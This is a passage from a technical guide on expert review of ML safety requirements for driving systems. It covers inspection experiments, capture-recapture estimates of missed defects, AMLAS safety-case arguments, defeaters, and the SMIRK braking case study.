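On balance, the team meetings added nothing. Among the professionals, discussion found new faults equal to 5.0% of the total, but the teams' final reports left out 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that some reviewers let colleagues talk them out of a concern and that others forgot what they had seen. The meetings took place a day or two after the reading, and Porter and Votta suspect that more findings are lost in practice, when the gap is one or two weeks. A moderator can prevent these losses by starting the record from the individual notes and asking for a written reason before removing any entry.

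### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers did not always get the same results. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises nine experiments on guided reading. In some, each reviewer looked for a particular class of fault, as at Lucent, while in others each reviewer read from a perspective, such as a tester's.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Did the guided method find more? |
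|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, university | Fault classes against no guidance and checklist | Yes |
| Lucent | 18, industry | Fault classes against no guidance and checklist | Yes |
| Bari | 30, university | Fault classes against no guidance and checklist | No |
| Strathclyde | 50, university | Fault classes against checklist | In one document out of two |
| Linköping | 24, university | Fault classes against checklist | No |
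| NASA | 25, industry | Perspectives against no guidance | Yes for simulated teams; for individuals, only in general documents |
| Kaiserslautern | 51, university | Perspectives against no guidance | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66, university | Perspectives against no guidance | Yes, except among the most experienced |
| Trondheim | 48, university | Perspectives with extra instructions against the NASA version | No |

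The groups in Bari, Strathclyde and Linköping used the same two documents as the original experiment. A later analysis of the five experiments on fault classes offered two explanations for the different results. Reviewers in the two successful experiments knew the notation better, and they were in the United States, where cruise control was more common than in Europe. If familiarity with cruise control made the difference, that would be a good argument for using domain experts, but this explanation could not be tested with the data. The NASA experiment is some evidence against it, since its more experienced reviewers did not find more defects.

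Regnell and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 30 graduate students who read as users, testers or designers. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. A simulation indicated that 30 people were enough to reveal even fairly small differences.

Giving similar people different roles may therefore do little to widen what a panel notices. A test driver and an ML engineer also differ in what they know, so the result may not apply to them. But if a team can't recruit a test driver, an ML engineer told to "think like a driver" may not be a good substitute.

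### Estimating the total from two lists

To count the deer in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. If half the deer they catch on a second day have marks, the first day's catch was probably about half the population. In a review, each reviewer's list takes the place of one day's catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects and reviewer B finds 10, and six are on both lists.

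1. Between them, they know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects.
2. B found six of A's 12, or half.
3. If A's 12 are typical of all the defects, B found about half of the total as well.
4. B found 10, so the total is about 20, and the two reviewers have missed about four.

The estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared findings. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It divides by zero if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, avoids this problem and gives 19.4 in this example.

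The estimate is sensitive to how the moderator matches findings. One reviewer might write "no lower limit on visibility" and another "fog not defined" for the same defect. If the moderator counts one such pair as two defects, the overlap falls to five, the number of different findings rises to 17, and the estimated total rises to 24. The reviewers then seem to have missed seven defects instead of four.

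The moderator must also remove mistaken findings before calculating. If three of A's 12 findings were wrong and B did not share them, the estimated total is 9 × 10 / 6 = 15 defects. The reviewers have found 13 of these and missed about two.

Two teams that separately analyse the hazards of the same system can also use this method. For example, if their HAZOP studies of the pedestrian detector list 18 and 15 hazards, with nine in common, they have found 24 between them and agree on only 38% of those. The estimated total is 30. A project with only one team would have no overlap to measure, so it would not get this warning that its list was incomplete.

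### Why defects must be equally easy to find

The two-list formula assumes that both reviewers read the same version of the document, that neither influences the other, and that every defect is equally easy to find. Freezing the document before the review satisfies the first condition, but the other two are harder to meet.

Suppose B sees A's notes and adds four of A's findings to B's original ten. A's list still has 12 defects and B's now has 14, with ten in common, so the estimated total is 16.8. The reviewers still know of 16 defects, but they now appear to have missed only about one.

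Some defects are harder to find than others, which also makes the estimate too low. Suppose a document has ten obvious defects, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and ten subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds ten defects, and both find the same 8.2, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 12.2. Together they find 11.8, so the review seems almost complete, but they miss about eight of the 20.

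Some defects in ML requirements are much harder to notice than others, which is a serious problem for estimating how many the reviewers have missed. Most reviewers will notice a missing unit, but few will work out that a required accuracy of 0.93 permits a model that never reports a pedestrian.

### Five reviewers and the jackknife

With more reviewers, the moderator can use an estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The best known is the jackknife, which is based on how much shorter the combined list would be with one fewer reviewer.

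Suppose five reviewers made 30 different findings, 14 of which were each made by only one reviewer. Leaving out one reviewer would lose the findings that nobody else made, an average of 14/5 = 2.8, so four reviewers would have found 27.2 on average.

The simplest version, called the first-order jackknife, assumes that the number of missed defects is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. If five reviewers miss *x* defects, four miss 1.25*x*. The difference, 0.25*x*, equals 2.8, so *x* is 11.2 and the total is about 41. The general formula is *D* + *f*₁(*k* − 1)/*k*, where *D* is the number of different findings, *f*₁ is the number that only one reviewer made, and *k* is the number of reviewers.

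The formula can't be used to identify a very poor review. Even if none of their findings overlap, the estimated total for five reviewers is at most 1.8 times the number of defects they found, so they always appear to have found at least 56% of the defects. For three reviewers, the minimum is 60%. Yet none of the professional teams at Lucent found more than 55% of the known faults. Higher-order versions of the jackknife can give larger totals, but they are less stable.

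### Testing the estimates against known defects

Early users of capture-recapture in software could not check their estimates because they didn't know how many defects their documents had. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested the method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, using reviews that software professionals at NASA had made of requirements documents with known defects. One document described a cash machine and had 29 defects in 17 pages, another described a parking garage, and two were specifications for satellite ground software.

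Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more reviewers, applied six estimators to each team's lists, and compared the estimated totals with the real ones. The estimates were typically too low. They considered none of the estimators accurate enough to use with fewer than four reviewers. With three reviewers, even the jackknife had a median error of more than 27%.

They recommend the jackknife for four or five reviewers, where its median error was between 5% and 16%, but individual results varied widely and some were far too high. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that most of the evaluations it reviewed also recommended the jackknife, but that researchers still needed more experience of applying the method.

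A 15% error in the estimated total number of defects can mean a much larger error in the number still in the document, which is what a safety team cares about. Suppose there are 40 defects and the panel has found 28, so 12 remain. An estimate that is 15% too low puts the total at 34 and the number remaining at six, half the real figure.

The true errors may also be larger than the published ones. The "known" defects in the satellite documents were those that people discovered later in development, so the count omits any defect that nobody discovered.

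The NASA reviewers were also fairly similar in ability, which Briand and colleagues attribute to a mature organisation. The jackknife they recommend assumes equally able reviewers. A panel for ML requirements fits that assumption less well, because its members are deliberately chosen to be good at finding different things.

### The case for using two reviewers

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, don't accept the minimum of four reviewers. They point out that a team only needs to know whether to review the document again, and that an inaccurate estimate of the number of defects can still lead to the right decision.

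For instance, an organisation might require its reviews to find at least 57% of defects. If two reviewers find 20 of 30, they have found 67% and the document should pass. If the organisation underestimates the total by 20%, it will calculate that they found 20 of 24, or 83%, and the document will still pass.

El Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 two-person code reviews in each of 48 conditions, varying the reviewers' ability and the difficulty of the defects. In most conditions, using Chapman's formula to decide whether to review the code again led to better decisions than the usual practice of never doing so. But they were not fully satisfied with the results, because the decisions were often right less than 70% of the time.

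The formula did worst when a second review was most necessary. In one condition, two weak reviewers looked for difficult defects and found only about 6%. With a required level of 57%, the formula led to the right decision in 5% of the simulated reviews. This is because if one reviewer finds two defects and the other finds none, Chapman's formula gives a total of (3 × 1) / 1 − 1 = 2, which implies that nothing is left to find.

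For a safety review, Briand and colleagues' minimum of four reviewers is the safer choice. Stopping too early could leave a dangerous gap in the requirements, whereas another review takes only a few days.

### Gaps that nobody on the panel can recognise

Adding reviewers or improving the formula can't reveal a defect that no one on the panel would recognise. The two reviewers found 12 and 10 defects, with six in common, so the estimated total is 20. Suppose the requirements also have ten gaps that only someone who had studied image models would notice, such as no requirement covering street art that a detector mistakes for a bus. If both reviewers are driver-safety engineers, they won't find these gaps, and the estimate will stay at 20 although the real total is now 30.

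Adding reviewers makes a panel more likely to find a defect that is hard to find, but it doesn't help with one that no reviewer can find. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of finding a defect, a panel of 20 has an 88% chance.

The estimate therefore covers only the defects that people with the panel's knowledge could find in the documents they received. The moderator should report it as "We estimate that about four more defects remain of the kinds that driver-safety engineers can recognise", so that readers can see that the panel had no ML engineer.

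### Reviewers who look for different things

Specialised reading causes the opposite error. Suppose a set of requirements has 12 defects in its metrics and 12 in its operating conditions. An ML engineer finds ten of the first group and one of the second, while a test driver finds one of the first and ten of the second. Two defects are on both lists. Together they have found 20 of the 24 defects, but the two-list formula estimates the total as 11 × 11 / 2, or about 60, which would mean they had missed about 40.

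El Emam and Laitenberger therefore advise against giving the two reviewers different perspectives if a team wants to use the estimate. In a safety review, however, specialists may find defects that general readers would miss, so it makes more sense to keep the specialists and restrict the estimate to defects that every reviewer was looking for. For example, if all five reviewers use the same short checklist for basic defects, the moderator can apply the jackknife to the checklist findings alone, although the estimate will then cover only basic defects.

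The moderator can also look at what the unshared findings are about. If the driver's findings are about weather and the engineer's are about metrics, the overlap is probably small because their expertise differs. If two people who know the same subject and read for the same purpose share hardly any findings, they have probably missed many more.

### Asking reviewers how much they found

A much simpler method is to ask the reviewers for an estimate. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) had 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom search program code for defects and then estimate what percentage they had found. The code contained between 8 and 11 known defects. The median error in the total number of defects implied by their answers was zero, and half of the estimates were between 25% too low and 21%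 too high. One engineer, who normally worked on a different platform, greatly overestimated the number of defects.

A panel can use even one reviewer's estimate of the share of defects they have found. If a reviewer has found 12 defects and believes these are 60% of the total, the implied total is 20. If the whole panel knows of 16, about four remain.

The experiment involved code, and requirements may be harder to judge because reviewers often need to notice what isn't there. People also can't allow for gaps they don't know how to recognise. Still, the question takes a minute and doesn't depend on overlap, so every reviewer should answer it in writing before the meeting. If the jackknife estimate is that three defects remain, but the most experienced reviewer thinks half of all the defects are still to be found, the moderator should find out why.

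Planted errors provide another estimate. If reviewers find two of three planted errors and 20 real ones, they have probably found about two-thirds of the real ones, which gives a total of 30. But with only three planted errors, the estimate is very coarse. Finding all three would give a total of 20, and finding only one would give 60. The estimated total is also likely to be too low, because planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues cite from earlier work on software testing.

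### A rule for deciding whether to review again

Few organisations have a rule for repeating a review. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard that El Emam and Laitenberger cite, more than half of those questioned had never reviewed any document a second time. Some organisations compare the number of findings with their past average, but a low number could mean a good document or a careless review. Reviewers given a fixed target may stop once they reach it.

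A panel with at least four independent lists can use the following rule, which the team should agree before the review begins.

1. Remove findings that turned out to be mistaken and merge duplicates. A second person checks the matching.
2. Calculate the total from the individual lists with the first-order jackknife.
3. Divide the number of valid findings, including those from the meeting, by that total. Review the whole document again if the result is below 70%.
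4. Whatever the percentage, review part of the document again if only one person found a defect there that could lead to someone's death.

The 70% is the higher of the two levels in El Emam and Laitenberger's simulation. They took both from published results for code reviews, so a team may have reasons to choose another figure. The lower level, 57%, would be almost useless for a panel of five, because the first-order jackknife can't give a result below 56%.

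Step 4 is included because a spelling mistake and a fatal gap count equally in the percentage. If one of five reviewers found a defect, each reviewer may have had about a 20% chance of finding it. All five would then miss another defect of the same difficulty 33% of the time.

The panel for the crossing detector made 25 findings, and the authors rejected four. Of the 21 valid ones, three came from the meeting and 18 from the individual notes. Suppose 11 of those 18 each appeared in only one reviewer's notes. The estimated total is then 18 + 11 × 4/5, or about 27 defects, so the panel has found about 78% of them and passes step 3. But only the test driver noticed that the requirements don't limit how quickly the light can change when the car leaves a tunnel. If a sudden change could blind the detector just before a crossing, the panel should review all the lighting requirements again.

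A review looks more complete than it is when some problems are harder to find than others, or when reviewers share training or copy each other's notes, so a result above 70% shouldn't count for much on its own. A result below 70% is usually a good reason to review again, unless the reviewers' findings overlap little because their specialisms differ. A panel of two or three can also treat a low result as a reason to review again, but shouldn't use a high one to justify stopping.

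The second review needs at least some new people, chosen for knowledge that the first panel lacked. They can also test the original estimate if they read the same version as the first panel. Suppose they find eight valid defects, six of which are among the first panel's 21. The two-list formula then gives a total of 28, close to the original 27. If only two of the eight were among the 21, the total would be 84. Even allowing for the newcomers' different expertise, the team should then reconsider who needs to be on the panel before holding another review.

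## Recording the results and building them into the safety argument

Most people who rely on an expert review did not attend it. A regulator or independent assessor has to judge the experts' verdict from the validation results, and AMLAS leaves the team to decide what those results include.

Known weaknesses in other kinds of evidence suggest what to record about a review. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists ways in which software testing can mislead. The test cases may not reflect the safety requirements, testers may skip steps or test the wrong version, and results may become corrupted before anyone analyses them. A review can go wrong in similar ways. The examples below continue the review of the crossing detector.

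| What may have gone wrong | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read an old document | The version of everything they read | Requirements version 3, hazard log version 4 |
| Reviewers lacked knowledge or judged their own work | Each person's competence, its limits, and any part in writing the requirements | Test driver: cannot judge ML metrics; proposed no figures |
| Nobody asked an important question | The questions, who answered each, and how much they read | Thresholds: safety engineer, all 24 requirements |
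| Findings disappeared when the moderator merged the lists | The dated individual notes and the merged list | 31 entries, 22 different findings, three more from the meeting |
| Authors corrected the wrong thing | The response to each finding and who checked it | 19 accepted, four rejected, two sent to the system safety team |
| The majority overruled a correct objection | The objection in the reviewer's own words, with the answer | Test driver objects to excluding snow |
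| The requirements depend on something untrue | Open assumptions, each with an owner | Cars approach the crossing at no more than 50 km/h |
| The whole panel missed something | The estimate of remaining defects, with its method and limits | About six remain, of kinds this panel could recognise |

Each finding also needs its own entry. The entry for the test driver's finding about tunnels might read: "Finding 14, lighting requirement, version 3. Nothing limits how quickly the light can change. Source: test driver's notes only. Possible effect: the detector detects nothing for a second, while the car travels 14 metres. Response: new requirement in version 4. The test driver checked the correction." The record should also include the four findings that the authors rejected, because an assessor may not accept their reasons for rejecting them.

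The moderator can test the record by asking an engineer who missed the review to use it to recalculate the estimated number of remaining defects. If the engineer can't, the record is probably missing the reviewers' individual lists of defects.

### The AMLAS argument pattern

The validation results are part of a larger argument, for which AMLAS provides a template. In the template's labels, G stands for goal, S for strategy, C for context, J for justification and Sn for solution. The first digit is the AMLAS stage.

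The top claim of stage 2, G2.1, is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The strategy, S2.1, is to argue this through the ML safety requirements, which the context element C2.1 identifies. Two claims then support G2.1:

- G2.2 is that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements.
- G2.3 is that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones.

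Both must be true for G2.1 to hold.

G2.2 belongs to verification. It divides into G2.4 for performance requirements and G2.5 for robustness requirements, and test results support both. Domain experts do not contribute directly to this branch.

The only evidence supporting G2.3 is the validation results, Sn2.1. In the accompanying justification, J2.2, the team explains why its approach to validation was sufficient, for example why it chose expert review over simulation. The pattern puts no evidence under J2.2, so a team could fill it in with a single unsupported assertion.

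Justification J2.1, attached to the strategy, explains how the team translated real-world concepts into measurable ones, for example by converting distances on the road into areas of an image. It also records the omissions that the system safety process must cover.

### A separate claim for completeness

None of these elements is a claim that the ML safety requirements are complete. "Valid development" in G2.3 could mean that no requirement is missing, or only that each existing requirement is a correct translation. If all 24 requirements for the crossing detector were correct but none limited late detections, a reader who took G2.3 in the narrower sense could still accept it.

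Paterson and colleagues say that the safety argument must justify the choice of weather and lighting features in their stop-sign example, but their pattern has no specific place for this justification. A team can create one by splitting G2.3 into two claims. The first is that meeting each ML safety requirement also meets the allocated requirement behind it. The second is a completeness claim, that the whole set of ML safety requirements covers every item on a named list. The two need different evidence, since recalculating a threshold can support the first but can't reveal a missing condition. The completeness claim, like the panel's verdict, should include the version of the list used.

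### Two versions of the stop-sign argument

The invented review below applies the pattern to Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector. The weak version is what a team might write shortly before a deadline. The strong version comes after five people have reviewed the requirements and their authors have rewritten them as version 2.

| Element | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| G2.3 | The ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements | Version 2 of the ML safety requirements is a valid development of the three allocated requirements, within version 4 of the ODD |
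| J2.1 | Mean average precision covers detection, false alarms and position | Three separate limits replace mean average precision, because a score of 0.90 allows the model to miss 10% of signs. The system team remains responsible for response time |
| J2.2 | The experts have extensive experience | Each question had a competent reviewer who had not proposed the figures. Experts could not judge whether misses cluster, so recorded drives will settle that |
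| Sn2.1 | "Reviewed and approved by experts" | Validation results, issue 3, with the individual notes, 17 findings, one objection and an estimate of remaining defects |

The weak version would read the same whether the required score was 0.90 or 0.60, and whether the experts had spent three days or ten minutes on the requirements. In the strong version, five smaller claims support G2.3. Their numbering is an addition to the AMLAS pattern.

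| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G2.3.1: meeting each ML safety requirement meets the allocated requirement behind it | A derivation of each limit, which a reviewer recalculated | Supported |
| G2.3.2: the requirements agree with one another | A comparison of metrics, units and thresholds | Supported |
| G2.3.3: the requirements limit every failure mode in version 6 of the hazard log | A table linking failure modes to requirements | Supported, nine out of nine |
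| G2.3.4: the requirements cover every attribute in version 4 of the ODD, or the team has justified leaving it out | A table of attributes and exclusions | Open, 21 out of 22; snow is missing |
| G2.3.5: the assumptions behind the requirements hold | Written confirmation from the team responsible for each | Open, three out of four |

The strong version may look worse because it shows that two of its claims are still open and that G2.3 can't yet count as supported. The weak version would have the same two problems but hide them from the reader.

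### How a finding changes the argument

The team can respond to a finding by revising a requirement, adding an assumption, narrowing the ODD or returning the problem to system safety. Each response changes a different part of the argument.

The reviewers' finding about mean average precision led to a revised requirement. Its new limits change C2.1 and the context for the performance tests under G2.4, so the team can't reuse test results that report only the old metric. Changes to robustness requirements also affect the data. In his version of this example for BSI, Hawkins requires data for every feasible combination of the listed features. Adding snow with three levels would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 5,184. At 59 different signs for each combination, testing would require over 300,000 signs instead of about 100,000.

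Another finding was that the requirements set no minimum performance for very dark images, because the detector should never receive any. Hawkins describes a pre-processing step that could reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the vehicle into a safe state. If the detector's requirements depend on this filter, the team should record that dependence as an assumption under G2.3.5 and ask the engineers responsible for the filter to confirm it. Otherwise, someone might later relax the filter so that the car can drive longer at dusk, without realising that nobody had required the detector to handle the extra images. AMLAS also allows a team to turn an assumption into an additional safety requirement, which is safer here because somebody then has to test the filter.

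The team could exclude snow from the ODD instead of collecting three times as much data. G2.3.4 would then hold for a car that doesn't drive in snow. This changes the description of the operating environment and creates work for other people, because someone has to check the forecast and the car needs a safe response if snow starts during a journey. Without these measures, the car could still end up driving in snow.

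The last finding was about the allocated requirement to detect signs within 80 metres. A car that approaches at 80 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 105 metres to stop. The ML team can't correct this, so it returns the problem to the system safety team and records that assumption A1.1, that the allocated requirements are correct, does not hold. The system team might lower the approach speed to 65 km/h, at which the car would need about 72 metres to stop.

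### Confidence arguments

The reasons to trust the panel, which the tables above don't give, belong in a confidence argument. The team attaches this argument at an assurance claim point. AMLAS uses such points to link to arguments about the data and the model's training, but describes none for the validation results.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed keeping confidence arguments separate from the main safety argument because safety cases often mixed reasons why a system was safe with reasons for trusting the evidence. Under their rule, everything in the main argument must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The test driver's 11 years of experience do not cause or prevent a collision, so they go in the confidence argument.

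They attach confidence arguments to three kinds of link, all of which occur in the stop-sign example:

- Between a claim and its evidence, the reader needs to know whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate. Dated notes help to show that the review took place as described. But even an honest and careful review is not appropriate evidence that the model's misses are independent.
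- Between a claim and its context, the reader needs to know whether the context is right. G2.3.4 depends on the list of 22 attributes, so someone must explain how the team compiled it. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, make the same point about any claim that covers all hazards.
- Between a claim and the smaller claims under it, the reader needs to know why these are enough. Here, the team has to explain why G2.3.1 to G2.3.5 together make the requirements valid.

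Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues find that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than appropriateness. A team may therefore be tempted to write at length about the reviewers' qualifications and say little about whether a review could show that the requirements are valid and complete.

A confidence argument must also deal with assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. The team identifies the gaps and then justifies accepting those that remain. A gap may be acceptable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or would hardly change the main argument if found. In an insulin pump example, the paper considers whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. It accepts this gap because nobody had reported such faults in the software and because tests of the pump would reveal an error in the document.

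The stop-sign review panel might not include anyone who has driven the northern part of the route. The weather there may be different, and G2.3.4 depends on the panel's knowledge of the weather, so contrary evidence could easily exist. The team should not accept this gap and needs another reviewer or local weather records.

The paper also recommends checking whether separate parts of an argument share a weakness. Domain experts help set the range of conditions in the stop-sign requirements, and in the BSI version they also suggest difficult combinations for the test images. If the same people do both and forget about glare from headlamps, both the requirements and the tests will omit it. The test results will then look like independent support for the review, although both depend on the same people's memory. Recording who advised on the requirements and who advised on the tests would show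 this overlap.

### Defeaters

A confidence argument gives reasons for trusting a claim, while a defeater is a specific reason for doubting it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which only cast doubt on it. Suppose the claim is that a minimum score of 0.90 is strict enough for a sign detector. A detector that scores above 0.90 but misses a fifth of the signs on a recorded drive would rebut the claim. Learning that the only reviewer to approve the minimum had also proposed it would undercut the claim without showing it to be wrong.

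In eliminative argumentation, the team supports a claim by listing the reasons it might be false, called defeaters, and trying to refute each one, instead of collecting reasons it is true. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be wrong. The method can counter the tendency to look only for favourable evidence. But a list of defeaters can be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards, so the method does not solve the completeness problem.

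Assurance 2.0 is a method for building assurance cases that combines a conventional argument with a systematic search for defeaters. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a completed case also records the defeaters to which it has responded. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three possible outcomes for each one:

- The team refutes the defeater, and the original claim stands.
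- The team confirms the defeater, and must then change the argument and perhaps the system.
- The team accepts the defeater as a residual risk, with a written explanation of why its likelihood and impact are tolerable.

Until one of these happens, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule when an investigation is inconclusive. In the stop-sign argument, the missing snow requirement would make G2.3.4 unsupported, and therefore also G2.3, G2.1 and the top claim that the component satisfies its safety requirements.

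GSN also lets engineers draw challenges to an argument, but it leaves them to judge how much of the argument each challenge affects. The stricter rule in Assurance 2.0 stops a team that is running late from quietly dismissing a concern such as snow, but it also lets a trivial doubt block the whole case until someone deals with it.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate defeaters with an electrician who has installed a light. The bulb, switch and wiring all work, so the light seems fine. The defeater is that these checks are not enough, because the light also has to keep working. A domain expert who names a missing condition raises the same kind of objection, which the team can record in the argument as a defeater of the completeness claim.

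Developers should look for defeaters as well as reviewers. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, wants developers to challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it, while the design is still easy to change. They can respond to a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitoring the system in use.

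His example is another insulin pump, whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge is that the log may be incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps confirms this, because some patients had allergic reactions to the materials. The developers add allergic reactions to the log and a claim about them to the argument. They also write a confidence argument about how they identified the hazards, and set up a way for users to report new ones.

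The 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues also lists hazards for an insulin pump, including electric shock, which is missing from the 2025 list even after the correction. Both lists are simplified illustrations, and the pumps may differ, but a team that compared the lists would quickly notice the difference. Reviewers should therefore look for an older list from a similar system before trying to think of hazards themselves.

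### The cost of a longer safety case

Sub-claims, confidence arguments and defeaters all make a safety case longer, which can make mistakes harder to find. In 2006, the British military lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. Hawkins quotes the official review, which described the aircraft's safety case as "riddled with errors" and essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues warn that when teams add material "just in case", necessary parts of the argument can be missing without anyone noticing.

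Some people in the field also object to including defeaters at all. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, evaluators should receive the finished argument and judge it for themselves.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who build safety cases. All 19 used some form of review and 12 used defeaters, but 13 said the extra work discouraged people from assessing confidence. Only six mentioned using the results to help decide whether to deploy a system. Some complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Another problem was that rewording ordinary claims as defeaters can make a case look more thoroughly tested than it is.

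However, 17 of the 19 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. One organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it searched for defeaters for the first time, it found about 25 problems that were new to it, about 12 of them hard to fix.

Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, and nobody measured whether the systems became safer. The 25 problems come from one person's account, but they are hard to dismiss as paperwork because the organisation had already produced several safety cases without finding them. Few people mentioned deployment, but eight had used the results to correct weaknesses in the safety case, and a corrected requirement can prevent an accident even if nobody cites it when approving the system.

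Better presentation answers part of the objection. Separate confidence arguments keep the main argument short, and the software for Assurance 2.0 can hide or reveal defeaters. Hawkins suggests a separate view for resolved challenges, so readers can see that someone considered them. But hiding material doesn't reduce the work of producing it, so teams also need to be selective. Hawkins advises them to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the argument.

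To decide whether a doubt belongs in the safety case, the team can ask what anyone would do differently if it turned out to be justified. If the requirements don't cover snow, the car must stay parked in winter or undergo more tests, so that defeater belongs in the case. If a reviewer's job title is out of date, correcting the record is enough, because nobody would act differently. The team could also agree to stop searching after, say, two sessions that raise no doubt that could change a decision.

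The unresolved items should appear on the first page, where the person approving the system will see them. For the stop-sign detector, that page might read: "Do not drive in snow. Do not approach stop signs faster than 65 km/h until the system safety team has revised the detection distance. Do not change the image filter without consulting the ML team."

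## How published safety cases have used expert review

Developers rarely publish a complete safety case for an ML component, so outsiders seldom see what an expert review of the requirements found or changed. SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, is an exception. Borg and colleagues published its requirements, test results and safety argument in what they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not create the method. They give enough detail for readers to check what the reviewers improved and missed. Authors in medicine and other fields have usually published less about their experts.

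### The SMIRK braking system

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a model called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model then compares the detected object with the training data, and SMIRK ignores the detection if the difference is too large. This check, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something like a traffic cone.

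The operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within the four-second limit, the pedestrian detector and its safety cage must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres
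- miss a pedestrian in at most one frame out of five, in 99% of five-frame sequences
- place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position
- process at least ten images a second.

This set is better than the AMLAS examples because it limits flickering detections and separates missed pedestrians from false alarms. Borg and colleagues adapted the performance requirements from earlier research, so the inspection did not produce these advantages.

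### The inspection and its place in the argument

The reviewers all worked in automotive research and development, at the same research institute, university and four companies as the paper's authors. The inspection followed the six Fagan steps. Reviewers had assigned perspectives and two weeks to read individually. The lead authors then used the reviewers' separate lists of findings to make a capture-recapture estimate. A second inspection covered the specification for the training and test data.

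Borg and colleagues report that the first inspection led to two new robustness requirements. The component must identify pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The earlier robustness requirements covered only the operating conditions in general and a person's upright pose, so a detector that worked well for adults in suits but badly for children might have satisfied them.

In SMIRK's safety argument, the inspection results are evidence Sn2.2. They support claim G2.4, that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated safety requirements. These are Sn2.1 and G2.3 in the AMLAS template. The numbers differ because SMIRK has separate claims for missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

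The justification beside G2.4 is that the project validated the requirements in workshops across several organisations. This doesn't explain why those reviewers were competent to judge a braking system, or why a review was enough. For the validation results [J], Borg and colleagues refer the reader to their description of the inspection's six steps. They explain how the inspection worked, but the only findings they report are the two additions.

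Neither the paper nor the front page of the project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, gives the number of reviewers, the number of findings or the estimate of remaining defects. Borg and colleagues wrote in an early draft that the checklist and inspection protocols were on GitHub, but the later version omits both statements. The protocols may still be in the repository, but someone who reads only the safety case can't tell whether the estimate was high enough to justify a second inspection.

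Part of the reason may be legal, as Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project team therefore removed most of the information about who had contributed what, and the authors accept that this weakens their work. Another team could reduce this weakness by describing reviewers without naming them, for example as "Reviewer 3, eight years testing emergency brakes, did not write any requirements".

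The reviewers' independence was also limited. Every author's organisation had taken part in the hazard workshop, so the reviewers' colleagues, and perhaps the reviewers themselves, had helped to identify the hazards. The model's final tests were more independent, because the engineers who ran them, from one company, had not helped to develop it.

The inspection also took place after the team had built a working version of SMIRK, which may have discouraged reviewers from proposing stricter thresholds.

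### Testing the two added requirements

The size requirement proved relevant in the final tests. The simulator has one child figure, a boy, whom the developers kept out of the training data. The component found him in 99.4% of images within 80 metres but only 76% of those further away, where he filled very few pixels. The requirements don't apply beyond 80 metres, so the component passed, and Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness for the engineers of other vehicle systems.

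The appearance requirement should have exposed a more serious problem. The published counts show how often the component missed each of the three figures used in the final tests.

| Figure | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

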